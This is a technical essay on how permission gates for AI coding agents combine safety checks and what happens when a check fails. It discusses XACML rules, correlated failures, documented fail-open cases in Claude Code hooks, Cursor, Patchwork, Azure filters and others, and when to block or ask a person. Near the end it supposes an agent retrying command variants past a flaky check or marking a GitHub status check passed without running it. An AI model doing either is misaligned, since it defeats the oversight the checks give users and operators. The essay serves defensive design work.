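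### Combining rules that hide both states

A program that has to run or stop a command can't act on "Indeterminate". XACML therefore includes *deny-unless-permit*, which returns Permit if any result is Permit and Deny otherwise, even if every result is NotApplicable or Indeterminate. It also includes *permit-unless-deny*, which returns Deny if any result is Deny and Permit otherwise.

Under deny-unless-permit, a single Permit overrides any number of denials, although the name sounds cautious. If a gate applied it directly to the checks, the classifier's approval would overturn a denial from the deletion rule. OASIS recommends it for the top level of a policy structure. A designer can first combine the checks with deny-overrides and then apply deny-unless-permit to the single result. The gate then runs a command only if at least one check allowed it, none denied it, and no failure could have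 changed the outcome.

Applying deny-unless-permit separately to each check would be a mistake, because it would turn every abstention by the secrets rule into a Deny. If permit-unless-deny were applied to each check instead, the secrets rule would return Permit whether it had crashed or had nothing to assess. If all the checks abstained or crashed, the gate would receive only approvals for a command that nothing had examined.

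If the combining rule returns Indeterminate or NotApplicable, the program that enforces the decision, which XACML calls the *policy enforcement point*, has to decide whether to allow the request. A deny-biased enforcement point treats both results as Deny, and a permit-biased one treats both as Permit. The standard doesn't define what an unbiased one does. Any enforcement point may first try alternatives, such as resending the request or consulting another decision service.

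Li and colleagues object that the enforcement point receives too little information to make a good decision. The engine uses the extended labels internally but returns a plain Indeterminate, which doesn't show whether the failed rule might have denied the request. They propose a program that allows a request if the possible results include Permit but not Deny. That would be a moderate form of failing open, because it ignores failures only when no denial was possible.

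The engine can also return a status code for missing information, invalid syntax or a processing error. If deny-unless-permit replaces the result with an ordinary Deny before logging, the log contains neither the original result nor its status code. A gate should therefore save the individual results before combining them into one decision.

### Silence in many-valued logic

Ordinary logic has two truth values, true and false. A *many-valued logic* adds others, such as "unknown", and needs rules for combining them with true and false. A gate that combines several checks needs the same kind of rule for checks that return no verdict.

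Crampton and Williams compare XACML with PTaCL, a smaller and more formal policy language, in *On Completeness in Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control*. They leave errors aside, so each check allows, denies or returns a third value for "not applicable". PTaCL's version of "and" comes from Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic. It allows a request if both checks allow it, denies it if either check denies it, and otherwise returns the third value.

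| Results of two checks | Deny-overrides | PTaCL's "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Allow, allow | Allow | Allow |
| Allow, deny | Deny | Deny |
| Deny, third value | Deny | Deny |
| Allow, third value | Allow | Third value |
| Third value, third value | Third value | Third value |

Deny-overrides and PTaCL's "and" disagree only when one check allows the request and the other returns the third value, which is neither allow nor deny. Deny-overrides ignores the second check and allows the request, which is right if that check abstained. PTaCL's "and" returns the third value, which is right if the check failed, because it might have denied the request. A gate that receives both abstentions and failures needs both treatments, so it needs at least four values.

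PTaCL also has an operator that turns the third value into a denial, and one that swaps allow and deny. Crampton and Williams explain that these three operators are enough to build any combining rule for three values. XACML's set is more limited. No matter how deny-overrides, permit-overrides and first-applicable are nested, combining an allow with a "not applicable" always produces an allow. A designer therefore can't use these three rules to require that every check return an allow or a deny.

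#### Failures as sets of possible results

Instead of inventing a new value for each kind of failure, Li and colleagues represent a failure as the set of results that the check could have returned. For a failed secrets rule, this set is {Deny, NotApplicable}. To combine it with the deletion rule's Permit, the gate tries each possibility:

- Deny and Permit give Deny.
- NotApplicable and Permit give Permit.

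The combined result could be either Deny or Permit, so the failure matters. A failed ownership rule could only have returned Permit or NotApplicable. Combining either with Permit gives Permit, so the gate can ignore the failure.

This method accounts for the seven steps and also works for other combining rules. A designer decides only how ordinary results combine, and that determines how failures are treated. The method also prevents contradictions. If Deny outranks both Permit and NotApplicable, a designer can't accidentally let a failed permit rule outrank a Deny.

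The same method applies to votes, which a designer might prefer for combining several similar classifiers. Suppose an action goes ahead if more checks allow it than deny it. With three approvals, no denials and one failure, the action would pass even if the failed check had denied it. With two approvals, one denial and one failure, a denial from the failed check would produce a tie and block the action, so the failure matters. Abstentions also matter if the rule requires approvals from more than half of all checks. Two approvals out of four would then be too few, even if the other two checks had nothing to assess.

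#### A calculation with pairs of numbers

Ramli and colleagues found a compact way to calculate the result. They write each result as a pair of numbers, the first for Deny and the second for Permit. A 1 means that the check returned this verdict, ½ means that it might have done so if it hadn't failed, and 0 means that this verdict was not a possibility. NotApplicable is (0, 0), Deny is (1, 0), Permit is (0, 1), and the three kinds of Indeterminate are (½, 0), (0, ½) and (½, ½). Deny-overrides takes the highest number in each position and then makes two corrections:

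```python
def deny_overrides(results):
    deny = max((d for d, p in results), default=0)
    permit = max((p for d, p in results), default=0)
    if deny == 1:
        return (1, 0)
    if deny == 0.5 and permit >= 0.5:
        return (0.5, 0.5)
    return (deny, permit)
```

If the secrets rule fails and the deletion rule allows the command, the inputs are (½, 0) and (0, 1). The highest numbers in each position give (½, 1), which the second correction changes to (½, ½), or Indeterminate{DP}. If the ownership rule fails instead, the inputs are (0, ½) and (0, 1), and the function returns (0, 1), a Permit.

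With no inputs, the function returns (0, 0), or NotApplicable, as XACML does for an empty policy. If all of a gate's checks failed to load, the result would therefore be the same as if they had all run and abstained. Creating a failure record in advance for each expected check, as described earlier, prevents this.

A gate shouldn't use the same value for a failed check as for a conflict, because a conflict means there are two answers and a failed check has given none. The philosopher Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic has the values true, false, neither and both. One of the models that Ramli and colleagues criticize represented Indeterminate as "both", as if the rule had permitted and denied the request at once. Under permit-overrides, where one Permit should be enough, that model turned a Permit and a failure into a Deny.

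### Chains in which silence passes the action on

Deny-overrides considers all the checks together, but many systems run them one at a time. Firewalls, for example, commonly use the first rule that matches, an approach XACML calls *first-applicable*. If a check returns NotApplicable, the engine moves to the next one. A Permit, a Deny or an Indeterminate ends the search and becomes the result.

If a chain treats a failed check as an abstention, it passes the command to the next check when the deletion rule crashes, as Kubernetes does when a webhook fails under the `NoOpinion` policy. XACML's version of the chain would instead stop at the crashed rule.

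The engine doesn't always need to stop when a rule fails. Li and colleagues point out that if the failed rule could only have permitted the request and the next rule permits it, the answer is Permit either way. If the next rule denies the request, the failure matters, because the failed rule might have permitted the request had it worked, and the engine would never have reached the next rule.

Failures can also make a simplification unsafe. Crampton and Williams prove that first-applicable is redundant, because an author can get the same result from permit-overrides and deny-overrides. For two rules *r* and *s*, the formula is *r* permit-overrides (*r* deny-overrides *s*). Their proof covers allow, deny and not applicable, but not failure. Suppose *r* is a rule that can only permit, and it fails while *s* returns Permit. First-applicable stops and returns Indeterminate, whereas the formula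 returns Permit. A team that replaced first-applicable with the formula would not see this difference in tests where every check worked.

The order of a chain also determines which checks run. An early approval ends the search, so a broad allow rule at the top can prevent the deletion rule from running. An engine that uses deny-overrides can also stop early, once it finds a Deny. If the gate compares its results with a list of expected checks, it should mark these skipped checks as unnecessary, or the log will falsely report them as checks that failed to start.

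#### Claude Code's order of precedence

When several Claude Code hooks return different decisions about a tool call, the order of precedence is deny, defer, ask, allow. This is deny-overrides with two extra levels. Because ask outranks allow, one hook that returns ask is enough to bring in the user when the others return allow.

A hook that returns no decision has no rank in this order, and by default neither does one that crashes. Suppose the deletion hook crashes and another hook returns *allow*. The approval is then the only decision, and it usually skips the permission prompt. If the second hook had also returned no decision, the command would have gone through the ordinary permission steps. The approval is therefore most dangerous when whoever wrote the second hook relied on the deletion hook to catch the bad cases.

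Setting `onFailure` to `"block"` gives a failure the same effect as a denial. That is the right setting for a hook that can deny, if the user wants it to fail closed. It's stricter than necessary for a hook that only approves harmless commands, because a command without that approval still goes through the ordinary permission steps.

Trying every possible result leads to a simple test for any gate with a fixed order of precedence. A failure matters only if the failed check could have returned a stronger decision than the strongest one the gate already has. If one hook has asked for review and a failed hook could only have asked or allowed, the gate still asks. If the failed hook could also have denied, the decision is undetermined. The gate might still send the command to the user, but it should tell the user that a check that could have blocked the command didn't finish.

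### When layers share a cause of failure

Designers may accept checks that fail open because several checks examine each action, and all of them seem unlikely to fail at once. The likelihood depends on whether the checks fail for separate reasons.

Suppose three independent checks each fail on 1% of actions, and any working check would stop a harmful action. If all three fail open, a harmful action gets through only when every check fails. The probability of that is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

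Now suppose that a tenth of each check's failures come from a shared cause that disables all the checks together. This happens on 0.1% of actions. Each check still fails on 1% of actions overall, so its own failure rate looks the same as before. With *n* checks, the probability that all of them fail is

0.001 + 0.999 × *q*ⁿ,

where *q*, about 0.9%, is the chance that a check fails for its own reasons when the shared cause is absent. The table gives the number of harmful actions that get through per million.

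| Number of checks | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,081 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,001 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

If a tenth of failures are shared, a second check is still worth having, but a third and fourth add almost nothing. Three checks then let through about a thousand times as many harmful actions as they would if their failures were independent. If all failures have the same cause, extra checks don't reduce the risk from failures.

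Checks can easily end up sharing a cause of failure by accident. The secrets rule and the deletion rule may both use `jq` to extract the command, so neither works on a machine without `jq`. Two classifiers may depend on the same login or cloud provider. Different models may refuse the same text if the provider applies one safety filter to all of them. An attacker who finds a shared cause can trigger it on purpose, and the average failure rate is then a poor estimate of how often the checks fail on the actions that matter most.

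The effect is smaller when working checks often miss harmful actions. Suppose each independently misses 10% of them. Three checks then let through 1,295 harmful actions per million if their failures are independent and 2,262 if a tenth of the failures are shared, which is less than twice as many. But a fourth check would reduce the first figure to 141 and the second only to 1,136, because about 1,000 harmful actions per million would still occur during a shared failure. As the checks become more accurate, the shared cause accounts for more of the remaining risk.

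An operator can find this problem by counting how often two checks fail on the same action, but not by looking at each check's failure rate, which is 1% in every column. Among 100,000 actions, two independent checks should fail together about 10 times. If a tenth of their failures were shared, they would fail together about 108 times.

The combining rule can also limit the damage from failed checks. If three checks cover the same danger, the gate could tolerate failures as long as at least one check returned a verdict, and stop the action if all three failed. In the first example, where every working check catches the harm, this rule would let no harmful action through and would stop about 0.1% of all actions because of failures. If any single failure were enough to stop an action, the gate would stop about 2.8%.

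This arrangement works only for checks that can substitute for each other. If the deletion rule fails, a verdict from the classifier may partly make up for it, but a verdict from the secrets rule doesn't, because the secrets rule doesn't check whether the user wants to keep the files.

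## Documented cases in which a failed check passed unnoticed

Failed checks have passed unnoticed in an encryption library, Windows, GitHub, Microsoft's cloud and several tools for coding agents. The evidence for these cases varies in strength. Only the Windows case is a *demonstrated exploitation*, meaning that attackers used the failure against real people. A *reported bug* is a fault that somebody found and described, without evidence of an attack. A *documented default* is behavior that the vendor chose and explains in its manual, though it may still surprise developers who haven't read the relevant page.

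### OpenSSL: an error read as success

OpenSSL is a library that programs use to set up encrypted connections. A server proves its identity with a digital signature, which the client has to verify before it trusts the connection. OpenSSL's *Incorrect checks for malformed signatures* (2009) lists the three values its verifying function could return: 1 for a valid signature, 0 for an invalid one and -1 for an error. The function had no value for an abstention, because every signature has to be accepted or rejected.

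Much of the code that called this function, or similar ones, treated an error as success. In the programming language C, `!i` is true only if `i` is zero, so a test for `!i` caught an invalid signature but let -1 through. The repair is tiny:

```c
if (!i)        /* before: rejects only 0 */
if (i <= 0)    /* after: rejects 0 and -1 */
```

Because of this mistake, a client could accept a malformed signature as a good one. An attacker who controlled a server or could intercept the connection might have used this to impersonate another site if that site's certificate had a DSA or ECDSA key. Certificates with RSA keys were not affected. OpenSSL reported the bug and describes the attack as possible, but mentions no case of it.

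Google's security team reported the fault, and OpenSSL released a corrected version in January 2009. The patch changed 13 comparisons in ten files, so the mistake was habitual. OpenSSL also asked other projects to audit their calls to the function. Oracle's *CVE-2008-5077* (2009) describes a similar mistake in BIND, a program that looks up internet addresses, which didn't properly check the result of a different OpenSSL function. OpenSSL's interface kept errors separate from both verdicts, but every programmer who used it had to remember that there were three values.

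### Windows SmartScreen: an error that meant "Run"

Windows marks files that come from the internet, and a program called SmartScreen checks a marked file before it opens. SmartScreen can clear the file or show a warning that lets the user choose whether to run it. It then returns an error code and the user's decision to the part of Windows that is opening the file.

*Free Micropatches For Bypassing MotW Security Warning with Invalid Signature* (Kolsek, 2022) traces what happened when SmartScreen reported an error. Windows stored the final decision in a variable that started at 0, which meant "run". It normally replaced this value with the user's choice, but if SmartScreen failed, Windows left the value at 0 and opened the file, as if the user had read the warning and pressed "Run".

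Criminals used this to spread the Magniber ransomware in files whose malformed signatures made SmartScreen fail. By mid-November 2022, another group was spreading the Qakbot malware the same way. According to Google's *Magniber ransomware actors used a variant of Microsoft SmartScreen bypass* (2023), the signatures in the two campaigns were so similar that the groups had either bought them from the same supplier or copied each other.

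Researchers noticed the problem because they knew a warning should have appeared. Patrick Schläpfer, who analyzed Magniber at HP, found that the files were marked as coming from the internet but opened without a warning. Removing the signature brought the warning back. Another researcher, Will Dormann, then found that Windows couldn't parse these signatures, so it had no reason to trust them.

Microsoft's first fix, in December 2022, only stopped SmartScreen from raising an error for this kind of malformed signature. SmartScreen could still raise errors in many other places, and Windows opened the file after every one of them, as Kolsek had pointed out in October. By January 2023, Magniber's operators were using a different malformed signature that caused a different error. Google reported the new attack to Microsoft in February, and in March Microsoft changed how Windows responded to the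 error so that it no longer opened the file.

Google counted over 100,000 downloads of the malicious files in this second campaign, though not every download led to an infection. Safe Browsing, Google's warning service, displayed a warning for more than 90% of the downloads. This second check, from another company, was useful because it didn't fail along with SmartScreen. Still, if the remaining share was close to 10%, about 10,000 downloads had no warning from either service.

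Kolsek's company, 0patch, had released its own patch in October 2022, which also stopped the second attack. It showed the user an older Windows warning whenever SmartScreen returned an error, whatever the cause. Kolsek had considered refusing to open the file, as Microsoft eventually did, but decided that users would be confused if nothing happened when they clicked.

### GitHub: a skipped job that counts as success

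Developers on GitHub propose changes to shared code as *pull requests*. The owner of a repository can make certain checks *required*, so that nobody can merge a change until those checks pass. GitHub's automation service runs these checks as *jobs*, such as building the software or testing it. Related jobs form a *workflow*.

GitHub's *Status checks* lists eight possible conclusions for a finished check, including "success", "failure", "timed out", "neutral" and "skipped", which is more than most agent harnesses distinguish. A timeout is recorded as "timed out" and usually blocks the merge. But a required check passes if its conclusion is "success", "neutral" or "skipped", and GitHub reports a skipped job as "Success".

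Letting a change merge despite a skipped job makes sense when the job doesn't apply to that change. For example, a workflow might skip the Windows installer test when a change only corrects the manual, and the missing result shouldn't block the correction. However, GitHub also skips a job when it depends on another job that failed. *Troubleshooting required status checks* warns that the skipped job may then not block the merge.

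Suppose an owner requires the test job but not the build job, assuming the tests can't pass if the build is broken. When the build fails, GitHub skips the tests and treats the requirement as met, so the change can merge even though no tests ran. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but in the terms used for agents, a failure was treated as an abstention and then as an approval.

GitHub documents this default but doesn't say how often untested changes have been merged because of it. An owner can discover it by reading the manual or by seeing a failed build beside a pull request that is ready to merge. The owner can fix it by adding the condition `always()` to the required job, which then runs even if an earlier job has failed and can report its own failure.

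GitHub treats a skipped workflow the opposite way. If a filter on file names or branches prevents the whole workflow from starting, its required checks stay "Pending" and block the merge indefinitely. Someone who tested only this case could reasonably conclude that GitHub fails closed.

CircleCI runs checks for projects on GitHub. According to its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*, the company had planned to report skipped jobs as "success" but decided in 2025 not to report them at all, so that required checks must actually run. The drawback is that a required job can hold up a change even when CircleCI was right to skip it.

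### Azure OpenAI: replies that the filter never examined

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. A content filter examines both the prompt and the model's reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes what an application receives in each situation:

| What happened | HTTP status | Reason the reply ended |
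|---|---|---|
| The filter blocked the prompt | 400 (an error) | No reply |
| The filter blocked the reply | 200 (success) | `content_filter` |
| The filter examined the reply and let it pass | 200 | `stop` or `length` |
| The filter was down or too slow | 200 | `stop` or `length` |

In the last two rows, an application that reads only the status and the reason can't tell an examined reply from an unexamined one. The difference is in a separate part of the response:

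```json
"content_filter_results": {
  "error": {
    "code": "content_filter_error",
    "message": "The contents are not filtered"
  }
}
```

The unfiltered reply goes to the application like any other. Microsoft documents this default and advises developers to check for the error object. Microsoft's *Content filtering* described the default in October 2024, so it is at least two years old. Microsoft hasn't changed it, so each application has to withhold unfiltered replies itself or send them to another filter.

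Microsoft has changed its instructions for finding the error, though. Its 2024 example put the error in a field named `content_filter_result`, while its current example uses `content_filter_results`, with a final "s". A response from January 2025, which henry_coding101 (2025) posted on Microsoft's community forum in *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, contained both fields. The error was in the singular field, and the plural one was an empty object. An application that followed the current instructions would have found no error in that response.

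The user had noticed the problem while testing a blocklist for a Cantonese term for wrist-cutting. The filter blocked prompts containing the term but let through a reply in which the model used the term and explained it as clapping one's hands. Without a test phrase that the filter should have blocked, the user would have had little reason to look at the filter's results. According to the post's title, the error appeared every time, so this was a reported bug and not a short outage. One reply in the thread recommended refining the blocklist's pattern, as if the filter had examined the text and missed the term. That could help only if the pattern itself was making the filter fail. The thread contains no official fix.

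An application can avoid depending on the name of the error field by checking for positive results. In API versions that return annotations, a reply that passes the filter has an entry for each of the four categories, such as "not filtered, severity safe". An application can require all four entries and treat an empty object as a failure. Microsoft's example of a clean reply without annotations has no filter information, so an application that receives such replies can only look for the error.

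### Microsoft's agent guardrails: controls that never ran

A filter may also work in one part of a system and be absent from another. In December 2025, a user of Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, asked why a custom filter blocked text on the platform's test page but not when an agent called the same model. Varshney (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, replied that the filter was working for the model but might not be "consistently applied" in the older version of the agent software. The agent's unfiltered text looked the same as text that had passed the filter. The user discovered the difference only by trying both routes, and using the test page alone would have wrongly suggested that the filter worked for the agent too.

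Microsoft documents some gaps of this kind in its newer agent guardrails, which are still in preview. A guardrail is a named set of controls that an administrator can apply to both models and agents. Two of the available controls work only for models. One of them, groundedness detection, flags statements that the source material doesn't support. If an administrator applies a guardrail with this control to an agent, the control has no effect, although the guardrail still includes it.

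Assigning a guardrail to an agent completely replaces the guardrail on its underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail scans the user's input and the final output for violence, but not the tool calls or the tools' responses. Microsoft tells administrators who notice harmful content in tool calls to verify that the guardrail covers them. This advice is sound but helps only after someone has noticed the harmful content.

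### Policy hooks in coding agents

#### Hooks that couldn't start

By default, a Claude Code hook that can't start doesn't block the tool call. In *Claude Code Hook Exit 127?*, a guide from the software company Aident, Mercer describes a case that a user reported on Claude Code's issue tracker. The path to the user's project contained a space, which broke the command that was supposed to start the hooks. Eleven hooks failed to start a total of 6,865 times in a single session, and the tool calls proceeded.

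Each attempt ended with exit code 127, which conventionally means the system couldn't find the command. Anthropic had documented by July 2025 that only exit code 2 blocks an action, so Claude Code behaved as described. The numbers come from the user's report, and Mercer, a pen name for Aident's developer-tools team, doesn't claim to have reproduced them.

The session's records showed the failures, but the hook could seem to be working to anyone who relied on more obvious signs. Claude Code's menu of hooks can still list a hook that fails to start, and the script may work when its owner runs it by hand. Mercer's fix is to configure the hook so that Claude Code treats a path containing spaces as a single item. The newer `onFailure` setting covers this cause and others.

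A hook may also be missing without causing an error. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's cloud sessions don't read the settings file in the user's home directory. A deletion hook stored only in that file would run on the user's own computer but not in a cloud session working on the same project.

#### Denials that never reached the agent

Patchwork is a policy tool that can be attached to Claude Code as a hook. In 2026, its developers published an advisory about a fault that had affected every denial since they introduced the hook system. When Patchwork correctly decided that an action broke a policy, it sent the decision in a JSON format that Claude Code didn't recognize as a denial, so the denial had the same effect as no decision.

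The agent went ahead with actions that included reading password files and running destructive commands such as `rm -rf`. Patchwork was also designed to fail closed by turning its internal errors into denials, but those denials were in the wrong format too, so it failed open.

The audit trail made the fault harder to notice because it recorded the actions as "denied". In the running example, the log would have shown a denial for `rm -rf old-results` even though the directory was gone. Patchwork logged its own decisions but not what Claude Code then did, so an operator could have discovered the contradiction only by checking the files or Claude Code's own records. The policies were correct, so stricter ones would not have helped, and the format of the reply had to be fixed instead.

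#### Cursor's unreadable and ignored replies

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also lets users attach hooks that can allow a command, deny it or ask the user. In the forum thread *beforeShellExecution hook*, a user reported that Cursor ran a command if the hook exited with code 0 but returned invalid JSON. The hook had tried to deny a `git push`, which uploads code to a shared repository. A respondent on Cursor's forum confirmed the bug, passed it on to the developers and wrote that "for security-focused hooks, fail-open behavior is the wrong default".

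The user's script inserted the command's text directly into its JSON reply, so special characters in a command could make the denial of that command unreadable. The user suggested building the reply with `jq`, which handles these characters correctly. That would fix this script, but any hook that produces invalid JSON for another reason would still fail open until Cursor changes its default.

According to *beforeShellExecution returns permission* (2026), another thread on the forum, a hook returned "ask" for a `git push`, but Cursor ran the command without asking anyone. According to the March 2026 reply, this was a known bug. Cursor enforced only "deny" for shell commands and ignored "ask" and "allow". The hook worked and Cursor received its answer intact, but Cursor treated a request for review as if the hook had abstained. The user noticed because the attempted push was visible. There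 was no date for a fix.

A user also reported, in *Race condition silently disables hooks that exit quickly*, that Cursor sometimes received only part of a hook's output, or none, and then allowed a command that the hook had denied. If so, even a correctly written hook could fail to block a command. The evidence for this bug is weaker than for the two that Cursor confirmed in forum replies.

### Objections instead of approvals

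In most of these cases, the software that made the final decision looked for an objection and went ahead when it found none. The failure often left a trace, but in a place the software didn't check.

| Case | Type of evidence | What was enough to go ahead | Where the failure left a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | Reported bug | Any result except 0 | The value -1 |
| SmartScreen | Demonstrated exploitation | A starting value that nobody had changed | The error code |
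| GitHub jobs | Documented default | The conclusion "skipped" | The failed job before it |
| Azure content filter | Documented default and a reported bug | An ordinary status and reason | An error object |
| Claude Code hooks | User report of a documented default | Any exit code except 2, without a decision | The session's records |
| Patchwork | Developers' advisory | A reply without a recognizable denial | Nowhere in the audit trail, which showed a denial |
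| Cursor's invalid JSON | Bug confirmed on the vendor's forum | Exit code 0, with an unreadable reply | The malformed reply |

Requiring an explicit approval works well when a check is expected to answer every time, but it may not suit checks that can abstain. OpenSSL could require one with almost no downside, because a signature check never abstains. Once its programmers accepted only positive results, every invalid signature and every error led to a rejection, and valid signatures still passed. SmartScreen was similar, since Windows expected an answer about every marked file.

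The OpenSSL case shows how an error can be treated as permission, but its one-line repair won't work for most agent policies. Unlike the OpenSSL check, GitHub jobs and agent hooks often correctly give no verdict, as the secrets rule does.

The cases also differ in where the failure happened. At GitHub and in the Claude Code session, the check didn't run. Patchwork's check ran and reached the right decision, but the decision was lost before it took effect. Asking whether the check works would have uncovered only the first problem, so an operator also has to find out whether a denial stops the action.

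SmartScreen shows why it matters whether a repair addresses the cause of an error or the response to it. Microsoft's first patch removed one cause, and attackers found another within weeks. 0patch changed the response, and its patch stopped an attack that nobody had seen when it was written. Quoting a path correctly or building JSON with `jq` only removes a cause. Such repairs are worth making, because a check that works is better than one that fails safely, but the system could still treat the next error as an approval.

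Nearly everyone who noticed one of these failures already knew the right result. The malware analysts expected a warning, the Azure user expected a word to be blocked, and the Cursor users expected a push to be stopped. In ordinary use, people seldom know so clearly what to expect.

### How far the older cases apply to agents

The part of an agent system that reads a check's result is ordinary software, even if the check is a language model. It compares return codes, fills in default values and parses replies, so it can have the same kinds of bugs as OpenSSL or Windows. The Cursor and Patchwork cases show that agent tools, too, have treated errors and lost replies as permission.

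The older cases are much less informative about how often this happens. The record includes only failures that somebody noticed, and most of the sources don't report how many checks worked. The 6,865 failed starts in one Claude Code session show how many failures a single mistake can cause, but not what share of users have a broken hook.

These cases also don't cover several ways a language-model check can fail. A malformed signature causes the same error every time, so a programmer can reproduce the fault and write a test for it. But a model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. It may also give a confident verdict on a shortened conversation without raising an error.

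A check that fails open may be more dangerous with an agent than in ordinary software, because an agent that is denied a command can try another way of doing the same thing. Suppose each version of a command has an independent 1% chance of crashing the check, which lets the command through, and is otherwise denied. An agent that tries twenty versions has about an 18% chance of getting one through. The agent doesn't need to know about the fault or intend to exploit it. None of the documented cases shows this happening, but repeated attempts could find a fault like the Cursor bug, in which the command's own text could spoil the denial.

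Agents may also have access to where check results are stored. On GitHub, anyone with write permission can set the state of any status check in the repository, and coding agents often need that permission. An agent trying to get a change merged could therefore mark a check as passed without running it. GitHub lets owners require that a result come from a particular app, which blocks the simplest way of doing this as long as the agent can't act through that app. This problem didn't arise in the OpenSSL and SmartScreen cases because a certificate or a downloaded file can't edit the result of its own inspection.

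## Choosing what happens when a check fails

In several of the documented cases, nobody had chosen what should happen after a failure, and a comparison or a starting value settled it by accident. A gate that can detect a failure has six main options:

- It can *continue* and run the action without the check's verdict.
- It can *block* the action.
- It can *retry* the check.
- It can *use a second check* that covers the same danger.
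- It can *ask a person*.
- It can *allow only reversible actions* and hold back the rest.

Retries and second checks can fail too, and a person may be away, so every gate also needs a rule for when to continue and when to block.

### The probability of harm after a failure

The earlier example assigned a loss of 100 to a missed harm, 10 to a wrong block and 2 to a review. Chow's rule compares such losses using the classifier's estimate of the probability of harm. A classifier that has timed out gives no estimate, so the operator instead needs *h*, the probability that an action is harmful given that the check failed on it. The expected loss is then 100*h* for continuing, 10(1 − *h*) for blocking, and 2 for a review if the reviewer makes no mistakes.

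Suppose 0.1% of an agent's actions are harmful and the check fails equally often on harmful and harmless ones. A failure then gives no information about whether the action is harmful, so *h* is also 0.1%. The expected loss is 0.1 from continuing, 2 from a review and almost 10 from blocking, so continuing is the best choice.

Now suppose the check fails on 30% of harmful actions but only 0.5% of harmless ones, perhaps because a safety filter rejects dangerous text. Of a million actions, 1,000 are harmful, and the check fails on 300 of them. It also fails on 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless actions, so harmful actions make up 300 of the 5,295 failures, or about 5.7%. The expected loss is now 5.7 for continuing and 9.4 for blocking, so review has the lowest expected loss.

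This calculation uses Bayes' rule. If *b* is the share of all actions that are harmful, and the check fails on a share *r* of harmful actions and a share *s* of harmless ones, then

*h* = *rb* / (*rb* + *s*(1 − *b*)).

Odds are often easier to work with. Before the failure, the odds of harm are 1 to 999. The failure multiplies them by *r*/*s*, which is 60 here, giving 60 to 999. With these losses, review has a lower expected loss than continuing once failures are about 20 times as common on harmful actions as on harmless ones. If nobody can review the action, blocking has a lower expected loss than continuing only when that ratio reaches about 100. So even a strong link between failures and harm doesn't always justify blocking. But if the loss from a missed harm is 1,000 instead of 100, the two thresholds fall to about 2 and 10.

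The share of harmful actions also varies by type of action. If 2% of forced deletions are harmful, continuing after an unrelated failure has an expected loss of 2, the same as for a review. With the ratio of 60, *h* for a forced deletion is 55%, and the expected loss from continuing is 55. An operator who uses the average over all actions will therefore underestimate the risk of commands like `rm -rf old-results`.

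Few operators know *r* precisely, because they have few harmful examples, but a rough estimate is often good enough to choose a response. Anthropic had 52 real dangerous actions in its early test of auto mode. If a check failed on about 30% of a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be from 18% to 42%. In the example, *h* would then lie between 3.5% and 7.8%, and review would be cheapest throughout that range.

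### Retries, second checks and reversible actions

Retrying failed checks changes *h* for the failures that remain. Suppose that, in the second example, a retry succeeds on 90% of the harmless actions, because most of those failures came from brief overloads, but on only 20% of the harmful ones, because a filter usually refuses the same text again. This leaves 240 harmful actions and about 500 harmless ones, which raises *h* from 5.7% to 32%. The expected loss is now 32 for continuing and 6.8 for blocking. If nobody is available to review, the best response therefore changes from continuing to blocking, so a gate may need a stricter rule for the second failure than for the first.

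A second check can cost less than a review by a person. If a backup classifier matched auto mode's early error rates (17% of dangerous actions missed, 0.4% of ordinary ones blocked) on the actions that made the main classifier fail, following its verdicts would cost about 1.0 at an *h* of 5.7%, half the cost of a review. This estimate is optimistic because text that one model refuses may make another refuse too. A fixed rule is less likely to fail on such text, but it covers fewer actions.

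A gate can also limit the damage from a missed harm by choosing a reversible action. Anthropic lets auto mode skip the classifier for edits inside the project partly because users can review those edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts every action by whether it is reversible and how much damage it would do if wrong. The gate blocks safe actions if its categories are too broad, but making them too narrow leaves somebody with a long list to maintain.

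In the running example, the agent could move `old-results` to a holding folder instead of deleting it. If the user still wants the files, the loss might then be 5, for moving them back, instead of 100. But the user asked for disk space, and the files take up space until somebody deletes them, so we might add 1 for finishing the job later. The table compares the options at three values of *h*.

| Response | *h* = 0.1% | *h* = 5.7% | *h* = 32% |
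|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.1 | 5.7 | 32 |
| Block | 10.0 | 9.4 | 6.8 |
| Ask a reviewer who is always right | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches half of the harmful actions | 2.1 | 4.8 | 18 |
| Follow a backup classifier | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| Move the files instead of deleting them | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

This substitution doesn't work for every action. Nobody can take back a password that the agent has sent to an outside server. Reading a file changes nothing on the disk, but it may put a password into the conversation, where a later action could leak it.

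Blocking every action when a check fails is sometimes dangerous. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, rejects ordinary actions when its gate fails but approves a few emergency actions in advance. The robot may still stop moving, stop applying dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask for help. These actions have their own policy with narrow conditions, so the robot can take them even if the main gate is down.

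### The case for failing closed

*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a check that fails closed on every error. The program searches a developer's prompts for passwords, personal data and confidential material before a coding agent receives them, but it doesn't check the agent's actions. A language model reads each prompt together with a written policy and returns allow, block or review. The program blocks the prompt if the model doesn't answer within ten seconds, the network fails, or the reply contains no recognized decision.

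The researchers argue that leaked data can't be recalled, while a wrong block merely inconveniences a developer. That supports treating a miss as much worse than a wrong block, but the decision also depends on how often prompts contain secrets. About 40% of the 927 prompts in the final test were sensitive. At that rate, blocking after an unrelated failure is clearly right, even with the relative harms assumed in the example. The share is probably far lower in ordinary use. At 0.1%, a leak would have to be about 1,000 times as harmful as a wrong block to justify blocking, which is plausible for the key to a company's main database but not for most internal notes.

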